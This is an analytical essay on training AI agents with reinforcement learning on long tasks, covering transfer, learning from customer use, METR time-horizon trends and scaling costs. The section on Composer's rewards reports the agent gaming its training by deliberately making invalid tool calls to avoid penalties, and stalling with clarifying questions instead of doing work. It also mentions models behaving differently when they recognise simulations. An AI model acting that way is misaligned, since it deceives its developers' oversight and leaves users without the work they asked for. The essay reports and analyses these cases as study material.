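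The harness makes transfer harder to measure. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. If a developer trains an agent on short tasks and then adds better compaction for the long ones, success on the long tasks may come from the compaction rather than the training. A fair test has to use the same harness for every model.

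Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained at a short context length may perform worse at a long one. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't necessarily carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about context length, which can differ from task length because a harness can run a long task in a short context.

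### A season of betting decisions

Some of the evidence against broad transfer comes from open-ended tasks. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked agents to grow a simulated bankroll by betting on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The agents could build forecasting models from decades of match results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds. After each of the 120 matchdays, the simulation settled the bets and supplied new data. An episode took 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

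Each agent played the season five times, and every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. In an earlier release with three runs per model, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average loss of 11%, according to Jacobs in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer*. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 34% in one run of that release and lost heavily in another, so the ranking is mostly due to chance.

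Beating the bookmakers is hard for anyone, especially with their margin of about 5.3%, but the losses also reflect poor judgement about when not to bet. The rules required only one bet per matchday and allowed bets of a penny, so an agent that saw no way to win could have staked £1.20 over the whole season and kept more than 99% of its £220.

The Kelly criterion, after which the benchmark is named, shows how expensive such a misjudgement is. It gives the share of the bankroll to stake as

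f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per pound staked. At even odds, r is 1, and an agent that believes it has a 55% chance should stake 10%. If the true chance is 50%, 120 bets of this kind typically lose about 45% of the bankroll. The agent could carry out every calculation perfectly and still lose, because it overestimates its chances by the same 5 points each time.

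Experts from betting funds also helped write a 52-point rubric for the quality of the strategies. Scores on it depend less on luck than profits do. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5%. It still lost money when it was given research papers on betting, and when it was run in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Grady and colleagues found that the agents adapted poorly when their strategies failed.

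These results are for models from early 2026, and the public leaderboard has changed since, according to AI Engineer's account of the talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*. They are also better evidence about judgement than about task length, because an agent that loses at the same rate in August as in May has a problem that would show up in a much shorter task. Chengxi Taylor, one of the benchmark's developers, blames the industry's focus on coding and other procedural tasks, which tend to have few acceptable solutions. On this view, agents need training on a different kind of task, not just longer coding tasks. Her company runs a platform for training environments, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

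Newer models also struggle when they have to work out the goal themselves. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on long legal tasks in which they must identify what the client needs. The highest listed score is 41.4%, by GPT 6.2 Astra. Separating the effect of the open goal from that of length would require testing the same agents on the same cases with precise instructions.

Agents in KellyBench see the result of every bet after the matchday, so the benchmark doesn't test late feedback. Late feedback matters for transfer because developers can't train directly on tasks such as running a business for years, so skill at them would have to come from training on other tasks. Patel leaves open whether it will. He lists trading among the activities that are hard to practise repeatedly, but KellyBench avoids this problem by replaying a recorded season, which works only because simulated bets can't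 affect the matches.

### Rising time horizons and unknown training lengths

Agents' time horizons have risen to many hours of human work, while the caps on training episodes that open developers publish are often much shorter, such as one hour in *Li²SAO*. Skills learned in short episodes may carry over to long tasks, but the gap could also reflect agents working faster than people. At the 20 to 40 times human speed that Kimi claims for K3's astrophysics project, a task that takes a person 16 hours would take 24 to 48 minutes, within the one-hour cap. At five times human speed, it would take more than three hours.

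Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests agents on 122 long workflows from 55 industries, shows that episodes of professional work can be short. If the published totals cover one run of each task, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took an average of 77 minutes and generated about 84,000 tokens per task. GPT-6 Astra took 39 minutes and generated about 42,000 tokens, fewer than in the running example's short episode. Open developers already train on much longer episodes, so success on these tasks wouldn't require transfer to a greater length, and length is unlikely to explain the failures. Gemini passed 45.9% of the tasks but earned an average score of 77.4%, so it often did much of a task without completing it.

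Closed laboratories may also train on far longer episodes than open developers. They don't publish the lengths, so outsiders can't tell whether a model with a 16-hour horizon was trained on ten-minute or ten-hour episodes. Better pretraining, imitation of long attempts and improved harnesses could also have raised the horizons. The trend would therefore look much the same with or without strong transfer from short tasks to long ones.

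### An experiment with known training lengths

A developer could test transfer by training three copies of an open model, each on tasks of a different length (about 40, 160 or 640 turns), and then testing all three on 640-turn tasks. The tasks should come from the same family and have steps of similar difficulty, so that the longer ones are harder only because of their length. The harness and context window should also be the same for every copy. At K3's list prices, generation for 100 updates of each copy would cost about $1.9 million in total, though a smaller model would cost much less.

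The developer should compare the copies at equal cost as well as after equal numbers of updates, since the 40-turn copy could get 16 times as many updates as the 640-turn copy for the same money. If the 40-turn copy then performed as well as the other on 640-turn tasks, the developer would have little reason to pay for long episodes in that kind of work.

The same test could help identify the cause. The experimenters could measure each copy's error rate per step, insert the same mistake halfway through a task to see which copies repair it, and supply a correct plan in half of the runs. If one copy's advantage disappeared when every copy had the plan, the advantage probably came from better planning.

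To test for transfer in a closed model, an outside evaluator would need access to the versions from before and after the laboratory introduced longer episodes, and the distribution of training episode lengths in tokens, turns and clock time. If the earlier version could already do tasks that took it several times longer than its longest training episode, that would be strong evidence of transfer. If only the later version could do them, the longer training episodes would be the more likely explanation, provided the laboratory had changed little else.

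## Learning from use after release

If skills from short tasks don't carry over to long ones, a developer needs long episodes to train on, and its customers are already running them. A customer who gives an agent an eight-hour task pays for the tokens and supplies the program to work on. In the running example, generating the long episodes for one update costs $44,000 at K3's list prices, and sandboxes add $2,700. If the episodes come from customers, the developer has already recovered these costs. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computation goes to running models rather than training them, and calls it a waste that this work does almost nothing to improve the models.

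The developer still has to compute the updates. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor estimates that with fully efficient software, training needs three times as many accelerators as generation. Not having to generate episodes would then save only a quarter of the computation. The saving is often larger in practice, since running episodes took more than 90% of the time in each training step for Yang and colleagues' search agents.

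### What a customer's episode lacks

A developer can run 16 or 128 attempts at a simulated task, but a customer usually wants only one. The training program then has no group average for that task and must compare the result with something else, such as the average over all customers. Suppose half the requests are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the program subtracts the overall average of 50%, every result has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, so the squared advantage is always 0.25. The average squared advantage would be only 0.09 if the program subtracted the success rate for each kind of request instead. Using the overall average therefore makes the gradient almost three times as noisy, and the developer needs almost three times as many episodes.

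Customers also rarely give a clear score. In *Continual Learning*, a talk on behalf of the training company Trajectory, Karanam warns that thumbs-up ratings are very noisy. People tend to accept whatever a coding agent does, and may discover five commits later that it broke the program. He prefers to learn from edits, undos and retries. Unlike a complaint, which shows only that something went wrong, a correction also shows what the agent should have done.

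The developer also can't reset a customer's computer to an earlier state. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that training servers usually can't access the environments where customers use the model, and that those environments return text, such as error messages, instead of scores. Its method extracts lessons from this text and trains them into the model's weights without using a reward.

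### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

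0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing nothing when p is below 25%. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

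*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor then applied the approach to its coding agent. Part of the attraction is realism, because Cursor can imitate a programmer's computer more closely than it can imitate the programmer. Cassano adds that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

Each cycle begins with a version of Composer already in use. Software in the editor records how users respond to it, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. The training program uses the rewards to compute new weights. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check for serious regressions, then releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

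Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the original rates, the number of users or the number of cycles. If the changes are relative and 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied reply, the new rate would be about 9.7%, a modest improvement to an agent that already worked. Cassano says the method can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one, so there won't be any feedback.

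The short cycle lets Cursor train each version on data from that version, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues report that the rewards are noisy enough to require large batches even without policy lag. Lag would also increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps. But Cassano told Sequoia Capital that accelerators sit idle for long periods while Cursor waits for fresh data.

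### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Its Composer model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a real attempt would usually be penalized and an invalid call kept the example out of the update. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Tab can similarly avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns zero. The programmer can keep typing when Tab shows nothing, but an agent that keeps asking questions never does the work. The share of responses with edits fell steeply before Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

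Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in real use, because users who need the work done will notice it, while in a simulation a successful cheat gets a higher score. This is true only if users notice before the training program scores the edit. If they discover a fault five commits later, the program may already have counted the edit as a success.

### Corrections and replays in other products

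Tencent trains its code-completion model on what programmers eventually write. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the text before and after the cursor and waits until the programmer moves on. It treats the code now between those two pieces of text as what the model should have suggested. A language model trims this code to the part the programmer needed at the time, and filters remove faulty code and passwords. The completion model then learns to imitate the code that remains.

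Over five months, Tencent's programmers went from accepting 25.7% of the model's suggestions to accepting 35.7%. The model's share of all the code they produced also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate didn't come only from the model making fewer suggestions. Tencent kept changing its data pipeline during this period, so these monthly averages don't isolate the effect of any one change.

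Shopify gets repeated attempts by replaying conversations. Its agent answers shop owners' questions by querying their store data. Every day, an automated judge selects anonymized conversations that went badly, and several language models diagnose each failure. The software inserts their combined advice before the owner's message and runs the conversation again from there. If the judge approves the new version, it becomes a training example for a smaller model, which also trains with GRPO on groups of new responses. Shopify retrains on both old and new examples so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier.

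Replaying is probably easier for Shopify than for most developers because Shopify runs the system the agent queries, and each query takes little time. The company estimates that the smaller model could cut annual serving costs from $27 million to about $1 million. It also reports that the smaller model has higher quality than the large model it replaced, but it doesn't publish scores.

Some training uses recorded episodes without replaying them. *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises* (Denton, 2026) describes an experiment at Applied Compute, which sells this kind of training. The experiment used a coding agent that often failed to submit its work. The training program inserted a reminder that the agent had about three turns left, then trained the model to behave as if it had seen the reminder, much as Cursor does with written feedback. The agent then submitted its work in about 60%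 of attempts, up from 22%, but the share that passed the tests barely changed. The method corrected a habit, but this experiment doesn't show that it can teach an agent to solve harder problems.

### Feedback on month-long projects

Composer's users currently respond within an hour of an edit, so Cursor can collect their reactions before the five-hour cycle ends and it replaces the model. An eight-hour episode would outlast that cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Cassano says Cursor is shortening the cycle for now but will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer.

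Suppose customers give agents month-long projects and score each one only at the end. One update in the running example uses 1,024 outcome rewards, so 1,024 projects would have to finish. If each project consisted of 20 working days like the long episode, generation would cost $864 per project at K3's list prices, or about $885,000 in total. If customers paid for this, the developer would save a lot of money but would still have to wait for the projects to finish.

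If the developer kept updating the model every five hours, the version that began a project would be 30 days and 144 updates old when the score arrived. The developer would have to slow to one update every 3.75 days to keep the policy lag to eight updates, with 8,192 projects in progress at once. A hundred updates would then take 375 days, plus an initial wait of nearly a month. The developer could switch each project to newer versions partway through, but the first day's plan would still come from the version that started the project.

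The scores would also be noisier. A month-long project would have 38,400 turns, 20 times as many as an eight-hour episode. Under the earlier assumptions about gradient noise, an update would need 20,480 projects to be as accurate as one based on 1,024 eight-hour episodes. Dong and colleagues expect a similar problem with corrections, because after weeks of work it is hard to tell which of the agent's proposals contributed to the final result.

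Most customers wouldn't wait a month to react. If they reviewed the work daily, 1,024 projects would supply enough scores to update the model every working day, and the scored work would come from a version about a day old. But daily scores have the same weakness as grading unfinished work.

### New weights or better memory

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn from streams of experience lasting months or years instead of from short, separate episodes. A health agent's reward could come from the user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor's from exam results. A neural network would combine such measurements into a reward based on the user's goal, and the user's reports of satisfaction would correct it over time. This would provide frequent rewards even when the goal is far away. It would still be hard to tell whether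 someone slept better because of the agent's advice or because a stressful month at work had ended.

Patel argues that some knowledge can be learned only on the job, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes an agent tends to make there. He imagines an agent in late 2027 that works with someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer trains the base model to match the predictions the agent made with the whole week in its context. This gives a training signal for every token, but it works only if the agent drew the right lessons during the week.

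*Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could achieve much of this learning without changing the weights. A day's work provides only enough useful data for a very small update, and trying to learn more from it usually makes the model forget other things. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, while Amodei is more optimistic.

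Whether a long context is enough depends on how much the agent has to remember. If an employee takes in about 40,000 tokens' worth of information a day, six months of work comes to 4.8 million tokens, the same as one long episode. At that length, the KV cache for Qwen3-30B-A3B would need 472 GB, which is expensive for one user but possible. An agent that processed 4.8 million tokens every day would need about 57 TB after six months, so it would have to rely on summaries and files. Patel also objects that people don't learn by storing everything they observe, and argues that compressing experience into the weights helps a model generalise.

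The two sides' views overlap. Silver and Sutton count adaptation within the context as learning from experience. Karanam recommends training the model on problems that affect everyone, such as a tool call that keeps failing, and leaving each user's preferences in the context. The developer would then not have to train on every customer's month-long project, but the model would still need to learn to keep useful notes over a month.

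### Customers' data and customers' work

An eight-hour episode may contain a whole program, along with error logs and messages between employees, while a code-completion example may contain only a few lines of code. Many customers' contracts restrict training on such data, and Dong and colleagues call for rigorous removal of identifying details. Removing these details gets harder as episodes get longer, and it can also delete the business rules that explain why the agent's work was right or wrong. Karanam suggests training on synthetic data that statistically resembles the customers' data, but a developer who generates new tasks has to pay for the episodes again. If the companies with the most sensitive projects refuse consent, the model will also learn less about that kind of work.

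A failed attempt for a customer can damage real work, whereas one in a simulation wastes computation. This gives the developer less freedom to let the model try unusual strategies, some of which might be better. One precaution is to release a new version to a few users first, as *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2026) describes for an agent used inside a company. Tests before release also help, but an eight-hour test doesn't fit in a five-hour cycle. The developer can either release less often or rely on shorter tests, which may miss faults that appear only late in a long task.

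## Whether long episodes limit the growth of agents' task length

If the cost of long episodes were already holding developers back, the length of the tasks agents can do should be growing more slowly than before. METR's time horizon is the best available measure of that length, and it showed no slowdown up to November 2026. But it mostly covers tasks with checkable results, and it is hard to measure for the best models.

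### The measured trend

METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 7 months for six years. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows each year by a factor of

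2^(12/d)

Doubling every 7 months is 3.3-fold growth a year, and doubling every 4 months is 8-fold growth.

METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks it used until the autumn. The agent must fail enough tasks for the fitted curve to locate the horizon. Suppose a test's ten longest tasks take people 16 hours each, and we draw METR's curve through the agent's success rate on those ten. With a slope of β = 1, seven successes give a horizon of 37 hours and eight give 64. With β = 0.6, eight successes give 161 hours. METR fits the curve to all its tasks, which reduces the effect of any one result, but the horizon still lies beyond the range of the data.

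Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in their November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. That is 10-fold growth a year. These figures are second-hand, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in their report's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

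The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested source of bias is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and the true growth faster than measured. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes, which suggests that some earlier doublings were unusually easy. But the best agents passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so this can't explain the growth since then.

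### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI also measures how often agents succeed at its researchers' real work. According to its November update, success on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These increases make it hard to defend the technology writer Ramez Naam's reading of the first figures, for January to July 2026, as flat. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* described the success rates in those first figures as generally increasing.

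Naam now makes a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimating that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

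Naam's figures and OpenAI's are compatible. If we draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. But the curve also gets flatter, and the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extrapolating far below two hours. Still, they show how agents can improve greatly on hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones.

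OpenAI warns that its staff may also have given agents different tasks as the models improved, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports. The success rates understate the progress if staff handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned which requests suit an agent.

Naam estimates that METR's trend implies 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap arises because METR's testers lack context, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave the METR-based horizons three or four times as long as the companies' figures.

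### How much computation the trend requires

A simple model shows how the cost of training would grow. Suppose that task length grows by a factor g each year, and that tokens per episode grow as task length to the power a. The developer trains on full-length tasks, makes the same number of updates, and keeps the model's size and context window fixed, so each token takes about the same computation. If the number of episodes also stays the same, the computation for reinforcement learning must grow each year by a factor of

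g^a

With g = 8 and a = 1, it grows 8-fold. With a = 0.7, it grows about 4.3-fold, because agents use fewer tokens per hour of human work as tasks get longer. The exponent 0.7 is an assumption.

The number of episodes may also have to grow. If gradient noise rises in proportion to the number of turns, as in the theory discussed earlier, the total grows by a factor of g^(2a) instead.

Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. The table uses a factor of 4.5 and is based on the assumption that reinforcement learning's share of that computation stays constant.

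| Assumptions | Growth in computation needed for 8-fold longer tasks | Doubling time of task length if computation grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.7, same number of episodes | 4.3-fold | 3.9 months |
| a = 1, same number of episodes | 8-fold | 5.5 months |
| a = 0.7, more episodes to offset noise | 18-fold | 7.7 months |
| a = 1, more episodes to offset noise | 64-fold | 11 months |

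Growth in computation could support roughly the trend that METR measures under the most favourable assumptions. Under the least favourable, task length would still grow, but it would take almost three times as long to double.

Reinforcement learning can grow faster than total computation for a while by taking a larger share of it. If the computation it needs grows 8-fold each year and the total grows 4.5-fold, its share rises by 78% a year. At that rate, it would use all the computation in eight years if it started at 1% of the total, or in a little over one year if it started at half.

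Generating the long episodes for 100 updates in the running example costs $4.4 million at K3's list prices. With 8-fold annual growth and constant prices, the same run would cost $35 million after one year, $280 million after two and $2.3 billion after three. With 4.3-fold annual growth, it would cost about $350 million after three years.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If that applied fully to training, an 8-fold increase in tokens over a year would multiply the cost by only 0.8 to 1.6.

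It probably doesn't apply fully. In one of Epoch's examples, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, and another model needed 5 million in December. The cost fell about threefold, so the price per token must have risen almost threefold. The saving came from using fewer tokens, which the exponent a already covers. Other savings come from replacing a large model with a smaller one of equal ability, and a developer training its most capable new model can't rely on those.

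Cheaper computation does not remove the wait for episodes to finish either. If episodes started at eight hours and their wall-clock time also grew 8-fold a year, 100 updates with a policy lag of eight would take 33 days after one year and 267 days after two. If it grew only 4.3-fold a year, they would take 77 days after two years. Faster generation could offset part of this increase, but it would not shorten the time agents spend waiting for tools or people.

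### Ord's and Newman's case for a limit

Toby Ord's essay for Oxford AIGI, the source of the earlier estimate of one bit per episode, quotes the software engineer Steve Newman on agents whose tasks last a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

This is true of a single project but not of a training run, since a developer that runs 1,024 projects at once can get up to 1,024 bits a month. The difficulty is that each bit from a long project is expensive and takes a long time to arrive. At K3's list prices, one bit costs at least $0.90 from the short episode and at least $864 from the month-long project priced earlier. The more expensive bit might also be worth more, if the agent learns something from the project that it can't learn from shorter tasks.

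Ord makes a broader argument about how performance rises with computation in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using two charts that OpenAI published for o1. The model's score on AIME problems rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computation for answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. The curve for o3 is consistent with this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

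These increases were affordable because reinforcement learning initially cost very little. In Ord's illustration, it added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. But xAI's July 2025 chart for Grok 4 suggested that the two costs had become equal. After that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total cost 5.5 times as large, and later increases raise the total almost in proportion. Ord expected one or two more jumps from using 10 or 100 times as much reinforcement learning, after which it would no longer provide cheap progress.

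The arithmetic about shares is sound, but the slope is less certain. Epoch AI objects that Ord reads the slope from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. A later version of the o1 chart partly answers this objection, because it includes relative numbers and confirms the factor of 100. The evidence still comes mainly from the mathematics scores of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

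The slope also fits badly with the growth in time horizons. In METR's curve with β = 1, a rise from 20% to 80% on a fixed task corresponds to a horizon 16 times as long, or four doublings. If Ord's slope applied to METR's tasks, each doubling would take 10 times as much reinforcement learning, and a year of four-month doublings would take 1,000 times as much. Developers could hardly have sustained that increase once reinforcement learning was a large part of their budgets. Either the slope has improved, or it doesn't apply to agents' tasks, or most of the growth comes from other sources. Ord attributes much of it to models' ability to use longer outputs.

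### Whether longer episodes explain the slope

Ord had linked the poor scaling to the small amount of information in each episode, but he conceded to a reader in an online exchange that this does not explain the slope of the scaling line. If the model learned a thousandth as much from each unit of computation, the line on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways but keep the same slope.

Growing episodes could change the slope. During the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, answers grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If the cost of a step is proportional to its number, n steps cost

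1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n²/2

A hundred times the computation then allows only ten times as many steps. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises with log √C, which is half of log C, so the slope is half what it would be with episodes of constant length. More generally, if episode length grows as nᵏ, where n is the number of steps, the slope is divided by k + 1.

Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining would take about 1,000 times more computation for answering, or 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning thus needs six factors of ten where pretraining needs two, or three times as many. Longer episodes would account for a doubling. The remaining factor of 1.5 matches the estimated difference between computation for answering, which needs three factors of ten, and pretraining, which needs two. Ord wasn't sure of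 this explanation, which assumes that o1's episodes lengthened as R1-Zero's did.

If the explanation is right, part of the poor scaling arises because later updates take more computation, not because their signal is weaker. Each update still has as many scores as before. A developer could then improve the slope with the length penalties described earlier. As the reader pointed out, a developer has less reason to do so if it is short of tasks rather than computation.

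### Replies about cost

Ord also worries about the cost of using the models, because users pay for long outputs every time. Epoch replies that the high cost is temporary. In its example, using AI to copy the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible, but could cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two if the fastest estimated decline continued. Epoch also cautions that very small models may never make good agents, and that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to perform better on benchmarks than in use.

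Even a high initial cost may be small compared with the value of the work. Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research with the point that the right benchmark is what people would charge for the same task. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, the long episode replaces 40 hours of labour, which would cost $4,000 at $100 an hour. A group of 16 training attempts costs about $690. This comparison favours training, because the developer usually discards the attempts and earns the money back only when the trained model does similar work for customers.

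Similar reasoning applies to building tasks, according to the discussion of Redwood's estimate. A developer can justify spending about as much on creating a hard task as on the computation to train on it, especially since later training runs can reuse the task. One participant thought $7.50 per episode was more realistic than Redwood's $0.10 to $1, assuming 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. The reply was that many training tasks are smaller and that list prices can be three times what developers pay. Even at $7.50 per episode, 100 attempts cost less than a day of a skilled engineer's time.

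Everyday use of agents by OpenAI's staff already reaches such sums. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least about $23,000 worth. A hundred researchers at the median rate would use $4.4 million worth in 18 days, which matches the cost of the 100 long updates in the running example.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the optimists' version of this argument. Models may need a million times as much experience as people, but the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This argument holds only if the developer can get that much experience. None of these replies makes a failed eight-hour attempt more informative.

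### Replies about the learning signal

Epoch's other reply does concern how much a model learns from its training. In a study of reinforcement learning at a much smaller scale than o1's, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Epoch also expects that better and more varied tasks have improved the slope since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

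Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's estimate of the training needed to rise from 20% to 80% from 10,000 times as much to 100 times. But the study doesn't show that a method with a steeper slope on short tasks keeps that advantage over thousands of turns. The evidence for finer credit assignment and subtasks has the same gap, because most published comparisons use much shorter episodes. Transfer from short tasks would address both the cost and the learning signal, but the evidence that it works for agents is weak.

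### Growth so far

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months does not show a slowdown yet, but the period covered by the prediction has another year left.

Most of the most relevant evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about training and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was sure that faster growth in computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it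 to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty.

METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, computation or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered the cost of long episodes.

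Naam cites a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, progress depends more on budgets, which can't keep growing at the same rate, and rising episode costs would slow progress sooner.

### A hard limit, a slower trend or a narrower range of tasks

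A hard limit would be a task length beyond which developers couldn't train agents at any affordable cost. The model above has no such limit, because each increase in computation allows training on somewhat longer tasks. Waiting time comes closest to one. If each round of results takes a year to arrive and training needs a hundred rounds in sequence, the run would take a century regardless of budget. Even then, an agent might learn the necessary skills from shorter tasks or from estimates of the final result.

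A slower trend is much easier to reconcile with the arguments on both sides. Ord's point that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of total computation implies that the computation used for it can't keep growing much faster than the total. Cheaper tokens and better methods could delay the slowdown or reduce it. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, task length would still grow almost threefold a year.

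Progress could also continue at its present rate, but only on tasks that developers can copy, reset and score. Patel worries that this would exclude work in business, politics and the law. Ord similarly suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skill. He points out that DeepMind's system for playing Go was better than any person but couldn't play tic-tac-toe, and that training on one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another.

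Some recent results fit this pattern. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Agents may eventually widen the range by building environments themselves, as Patel hopes, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training or evaluation.

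These failures are weak evidence that episode length is the obstacle. Scoring a philosophical argument takes little time, so a developer could run thousands of attempts quickly if it had a reliable way to grade them. A better test would compare tasks that take people equally long and have equally clear results, but whose results arrive after different delays. If agents improved more slowly on the tasks with later results, the delay would be the likely cause.
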